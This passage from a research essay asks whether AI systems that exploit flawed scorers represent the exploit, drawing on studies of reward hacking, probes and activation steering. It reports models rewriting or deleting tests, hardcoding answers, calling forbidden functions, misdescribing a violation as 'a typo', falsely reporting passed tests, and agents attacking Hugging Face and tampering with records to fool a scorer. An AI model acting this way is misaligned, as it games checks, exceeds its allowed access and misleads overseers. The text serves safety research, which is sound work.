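The definition of belief matters more to the selection argument than the impossibility result does. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their diagrams, so an agent believes whatever its diagram and observations make most probable, however long that would take to work out. This is what was earlier called entailment, and under it a predictor could count as believing the contents of an encrypted message that nobody could feasibly decode. A proof that the planner believed, in this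 sense, that the footage was false would not show that its search had computed this.

### Variables without human names

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's diagram has the same variables as the world's, and that every question names one of these variables. They acknowledge that both assumptions set aside the problem of translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. They ask what would count as an honest answer when the question is about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

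The theorem about goals has a similar gap. It recovers the probability that one state follows another, but someone must first define the states. If they are arrangements of atoms, the engineer learns how likely one arrangement is to turn into another. Someone must still decide which arrangements have the original diamond in the vault, which is what Christiano and colleagues' direct translator was supposed to do.

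Even with the right variables, the recovered model can leave out the relation the owner cares about. Richens and colleagues point out that when two features of a state change at the same moment, the probabilities generally aren't enough to determine which one affects the other. An engineer could learn that the pedestal and the picture always change together without learning that the picture depends on the pedestal. A looped feed is harmful because it breaks that dependence. To learn from behavior which depends on the other, the engineer would need an agent that also adapts when someone changes the pedestal or the picture separately. Richens and Everitt assume this stronger kind of competence.

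## What AI systems represent when they exploit a flaw

The theorems let researchers infer what an agent knows from its choices alone. When the agent is a trained language model, researchers can also read what it writes while it works, question it afterward, and examine or alter its internal state. Many of these models exploit flaws in the tests that score them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent may delete a test that its program fails instead of fixing the program. The deletion counts as an exploited harm under the counterfactual test, because restoring the deleted test would lower the agent's score.

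An agent that deletes a test might represent several facts about what it is doing:

- Effect: deleting the test will raise the score.
- Misleading score: the higher score will not mean that the program works.
- Violation: whoever set the task does not want this.

The selection argument is about the misleading score. Many of the experiments instead test whether an agent represents the violation, and an agent could represent either one without the other.

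These agents also work differently from the SmartVault's planner, which scores many plans with a predictor and then picks one. A language-model agent usually writes one step, carries it out, reads the result and writes the next. Training on scores has shaped which steps it tends to write. The agent therefore resembles the trained proposer more than the predictor, and what it represents is only indirect evidence of what a predictor must compute.

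### Exploits described in writing

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, gave it software and AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program, and a scorer compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and kept the scorer from measuring the real running time. A comment in o3's code calls this a "shortcut path."

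An early version of o3 exploited flaws in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and about 30% of runs on another. On one task in the second collection, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the second collection because it could see the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

To check whether o3's private reasoning also mentioned the exploits, METR built a classifier, and OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 past queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 cases that the classifier rated highest and 10 random cases from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking, much like the reasoning in o3's visible output, so o3 sometimes put the exploit into words. But because the classifier scored the reasoning, it was more likely to flag cases in which the reasoning mentioned cheating,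 and the check doesn't show how often o3 cheated without mentioning it.

The same bias affects any collection of exploits that people have noticed. METR found exploits easiest to recognize when the model described its strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent describes half of its exploits, and that reviewers catch 90% of those it describes but only 30% of the others. Three-quarters of the exploits they catch will then be ones the agent described.

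METR also compared two ways of finding exploits in runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores found three exploits, and an AI monitor that read the outputs found four, but only two were found by both methods. If the methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five the two methods found in all. If both tended to miss the same inconspicuous exploits, the total would be higher.

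A model can also describe an exploit as something more innocent in its written reasoning. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so no honest program can pass them all. The instructions forbade changing the tests, but on one task Qwen changed them in 97% of runs. In one of these runs, it reasoned that the test had "a typo." The test did contain a contradiction, but this explanation left out the rule against changing it.

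Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, was working on a difficult programming problem and had access to a forbidden function that returned the answer. After 23 failures, it wrote that it "might cheat" by calling the function. Both models exploited a flaw in the test, but only GPT-OSS-20B plainly stated the violation in its reasoning.

### A false belief about the scorer

A much larger written record comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran agents on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

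Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. Within hours, they found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Their instructions said that only the intended approach would count, and the paper describing the benchmark seemed to confirm this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included this check, and the answers alone would have passed.

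The agents spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. These actions fit the scorer described in their reasoning better than the one OpenAI was using. This is good evidence that their stated belief about the scorer influenced what they did, although earlier training might also have given them a habit of hiding what they do.

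The selection argument can't explain this belief. The agents represented using deception to get around a check that did not exist, which could not have raised their scores, and they left a real flaw unused. The idea of the check came from their instructions and what they had read. METR had seen a simpler case in 2025, when agents wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest from files that did not contain them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behavior.

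The agents in the Hugging Face attack also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents cheat. A classifier found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with their own records, and looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to trick the automated scorer.

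Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An agent asked "Are you trying to deceive me?" might therefore have honestly answered "no." Asking whether the score would be misleading would have been more useful.

These findings depend partly on how GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. They also had no access to the internal OpenAI model behind the other 95%, so they couldn't question it or alter its internal state to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

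### Admissions afterward

After o3 had produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit matched the user's intention.

The ten admissions show that o3 could recognize the violation with the plan in front of it, but not that it had done so while forming the plan. Someone rereading an old email may see at once that it was rude without having noticed when writing it. One useful control would be to give the same plan to a copy of o3 that hadn't written it. If the copy also answered "no" every time, o3's answers would be evidence of its ability to judge plans, but little evidence of how it had produced this one.

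METR dealt with part of the timing problem by putting the information into the task. In one experiment, it added an instruction to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, and ran o3 20 times with each wording. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought o3 might have found this scenario contrived. The prompt gave o3 information about what the user wanted before it planned the exploit, but these counts don't show whether o3 connected that information with its plan.

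The admissions also can't show whether o3 was answering as a direct translator or as a human simulator. METR's reviewers could read o3's code and see what was wrong with it, so either kind of reporter would have answered "no."

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information.

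Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. The models earned 0.5 points if their program compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, but they could also rewrite the function that ran the tests. To find out what the models represented when they rewrote it, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations that differed only in whether they involved taking an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. In the same way, they built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

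A model's activations lay further along the shortcut direction when it rewrote the tests. A random cheating run scored higher on this measure than a random honest one 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). Chance would give an AUC of 0.5, and directions for wordiness, formality and code style gave only 0.51 to 0.57. Because the sentences had nothing to do with programming, the result suggests that the models represented something like an illegitimate shortcut. But the cheating outputs also contained rewritten tests, which might explain part of the difference.

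The directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked cheating less closely and less consistently. Wu and Tang conclude that the models mainly represented the exploit as an opportunistic shortcut, not as a deliberate attempt to mislead. That would be a problem for the selection argument, because the exploit depends on the misleading score. But it is only weak evidence that the models didn't represent the score as misleading, since a model might represent a false test result quite differently from deception between people.

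Researchers have trained other probes on examples of cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three rounds. In one version of the task, Qwen could edit the tests it had to pass. In the other, it couldn't edit them but could still write the expected answers into its program. A monitor that combined several probes with features of the finished files reached an AUC of 0.997 at distinguishing cheating from honest attempts at the same problem.

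That figure mostly reflects cheating that was visible in the files. In 98% of the test set's cheating attempts where the model could edit the tests, it did, so a probe could do well just by detecting that the model was writing a changed test, without finding any information about whether the model represented the change as a cheat.

The choice of training examples also affected what these monitors detected. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors on all attempted shortcuts and others only on those that passed the visible tests. On problems with editable tests, the monitors trained on successful exploits had AUCs of 0.882 to 0.987 for detecting such exploits, but only 0.133 to 0.650 for attempts in general, so some did much worse than chance. The monitors trained on all attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. Researchers who study only successful exploits may therefore mistake signs that an exploit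 worked for signs of cheating.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labeled activations by which version of a model had produced them. They made two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of gaming weak criteria for a good answer. They trained probes on the activations to tell the two versions apart. They then tried the probes on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and compared the results with another AI system's judgments of the answers. On the versions that had seen at least some gaming examples, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

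In Llama, the signal was strong early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. An early signal could mean that a model represents an exploit before it writes the answer. But because the labels were based on the model's training, the probe might also have learned a general trace of that training, which would be present even when the model wasn't exploiting anything.

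A third approach looks for the kinds of input that produce unusual activations in a suspect model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies it to a reward-hacking version of the OLMo language model. Of the groups of inputs tested, the one that disclosed automated grading criteria produced the most unusual activations, at six to nine standard deviations above harmless groups. The result doesn't show whether the model represented that its behavior would make the score misleading.

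Activation oracles are closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. They are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that they can recover information that isn't in the text the other model received. It also shows that further training on a model's activations can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may therefore find no sign of tampering even when the model represents it.

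### Changing the activations

Altering a representation is a better test of whether a model uses it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues altered a direction for tasks going badly. To find it, they had models write 1,774 stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, in which the work went either well or badly. None of the stories involved reward hacking. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story.

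When Qwen worked on the contradictory coding tests, the component of its activations along this direction grew from 3.8% to 6.1% of their overall size during the ten rounds before it cheated. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After Qwen changed the tests, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks. However, reaching the level seen before an exploit did not by itself trigger cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating also reached it at some point.

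Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction while Qwen worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the direction at 25% of the size of the activations raised the rate to 87%. On the task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting the direction lowered the rate.

| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies in honest runs that pointed out the contradiction |
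|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

The last column gives the share of replies in which Qwen, after its program was rejected, said that the tests contradicted each other. At 25%, Qwen still recognized the contradiction almost every time but kept trying honest solutions for longer, so recognizing the flaw in the test was not enough to make it cheat. At 50%, it stopped cheating because it no longer registered failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message saying the test had failed.

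A random direction of the same size left the rate of cheating unchanged, so the effect depended on which direction was used. But subtracting a direction for nostalgia also lowered the rate, to 83%, and subtracting one for desperation lowered it to 64%. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their own direction in two, the part made up of emotions lowered the rate to 33%, and the remainder, which was more about the state of the task, lowered it to 70%. Something like frustration seems to have contributed more to the cheating than the model's assessment of the task did.

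This is the clearest evidence that an internal state causes exploits, but that state represents how the work is going, not the violation or the misleading score. Similarly, a person may lie because a meeting is going badly. Making them feel better about the meeting could stop the lie, but it wouldn't show how they represent the lie.

The effect also varied between models. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the direction lowered cheating on the contradictory tests from 42% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 56%. In GPT-OSS, which had access to the forbidden function, subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise the rate. The amounts added or subtracted in Qwen were about ten times as large as the natural rise before an exploit, so natural changes in this state probably explain only part of its cheating.

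In another test, Gemma had to complete a business assignment while a grader kept rejecting its work, and it could open a competitor's finished version. Changing the direction had no effect on whether Gemma opened the file. Its reasoning contained no clear sign that it regarded doing so as wrong, and the instructions were ambiguous. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction affects only cheating that the model represents as cheating. If they are right, Gemma took a shortcut that the experimenters counted as an exploit but did not represent it as a violation.

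A related experiment by Anthropic shows why omission from written reasoning is poor evidence that a model doesn't represent something. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, researchers strengthened a "desperate" direction in Anthropic's model Claude, which made it cheat more often. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, with no hint of the desperate state the researchers had induced. A state that arises naturally may be just as hard to detect from the text.

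Reducing cheating through training is weaker evidence of what a model uses to cheat. Jiang and colleagues penalized runs that their monitor rated as suspicious, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. Wu and Tang penalized runs that scored high on their shortcut direction, which also suppressed cheating. But such a penalty works as long as the measure correlates with cheating, even if the model doesn't use the measured state to cheat. Wu and Tang also tested use more directly by removing the shortcut direction while the model was writing, and this suppressed cheating less reliably than the penalty did.

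### Where the concept of cheating comes from

Language models learn from text in which people discuss cheating, shortcuts and false results, so they may have these concepts before any training on scores selects for exploits. Wu and Tang's experiment supports this. They extracted their directions from the original models and from models trained on scores with and without access to the tests. The directions from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original ones, where 1 means the same direction. The training greatly increased how often the models cheated but hardly changed how they represented a shortcut.

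Training improved the exploit. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests still checked the program and the program couldn't pass. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. Then they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with commands that only printed a message. On easier problems, where honest work earned more reward, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner.

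The scores are enough to explain this sequence. A rewritten test that still failed the program received a low score, so training made it less common, and one that passed everything received the full score. None of these steps required the model to compute that the score had become misleading. The shortcut direction was active during the exploits, but that might be because the model already had the concept and recognized what it was doing.

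For comparison, METR mentions an older system that learned to exploit the scoring in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant it to be played, so METR thinks it couldn't have known that it was reward hacking. Like the evolved circuits that picked up stray radio signals, it shows that a search can find a way to exploit a flaw without producing a concept of the flaw.

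A language-model agent can also find an exploit by trying it. If it changes a test, runs the program and sees a passing grade, it learns the effect on the score without having to predict it. The vault's planner has to predict the effect before it acts, so it depends more on its own computation. The language-model experiments may therefore understate what such a planner must compute about the consequences of a plan. They may also overstate what it represents about cheating, because language models have learned human concepts.

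A closer test of the selection argument would apply the same kind of intervention to a predictor trained only on footage and commands from a small test vault. If engineers found a variable in the predictor that represented the source of the picture, and switching it changed the predicted video, the predictor would be using a representation of the tampering that it couldn't have learned from anyone's description.
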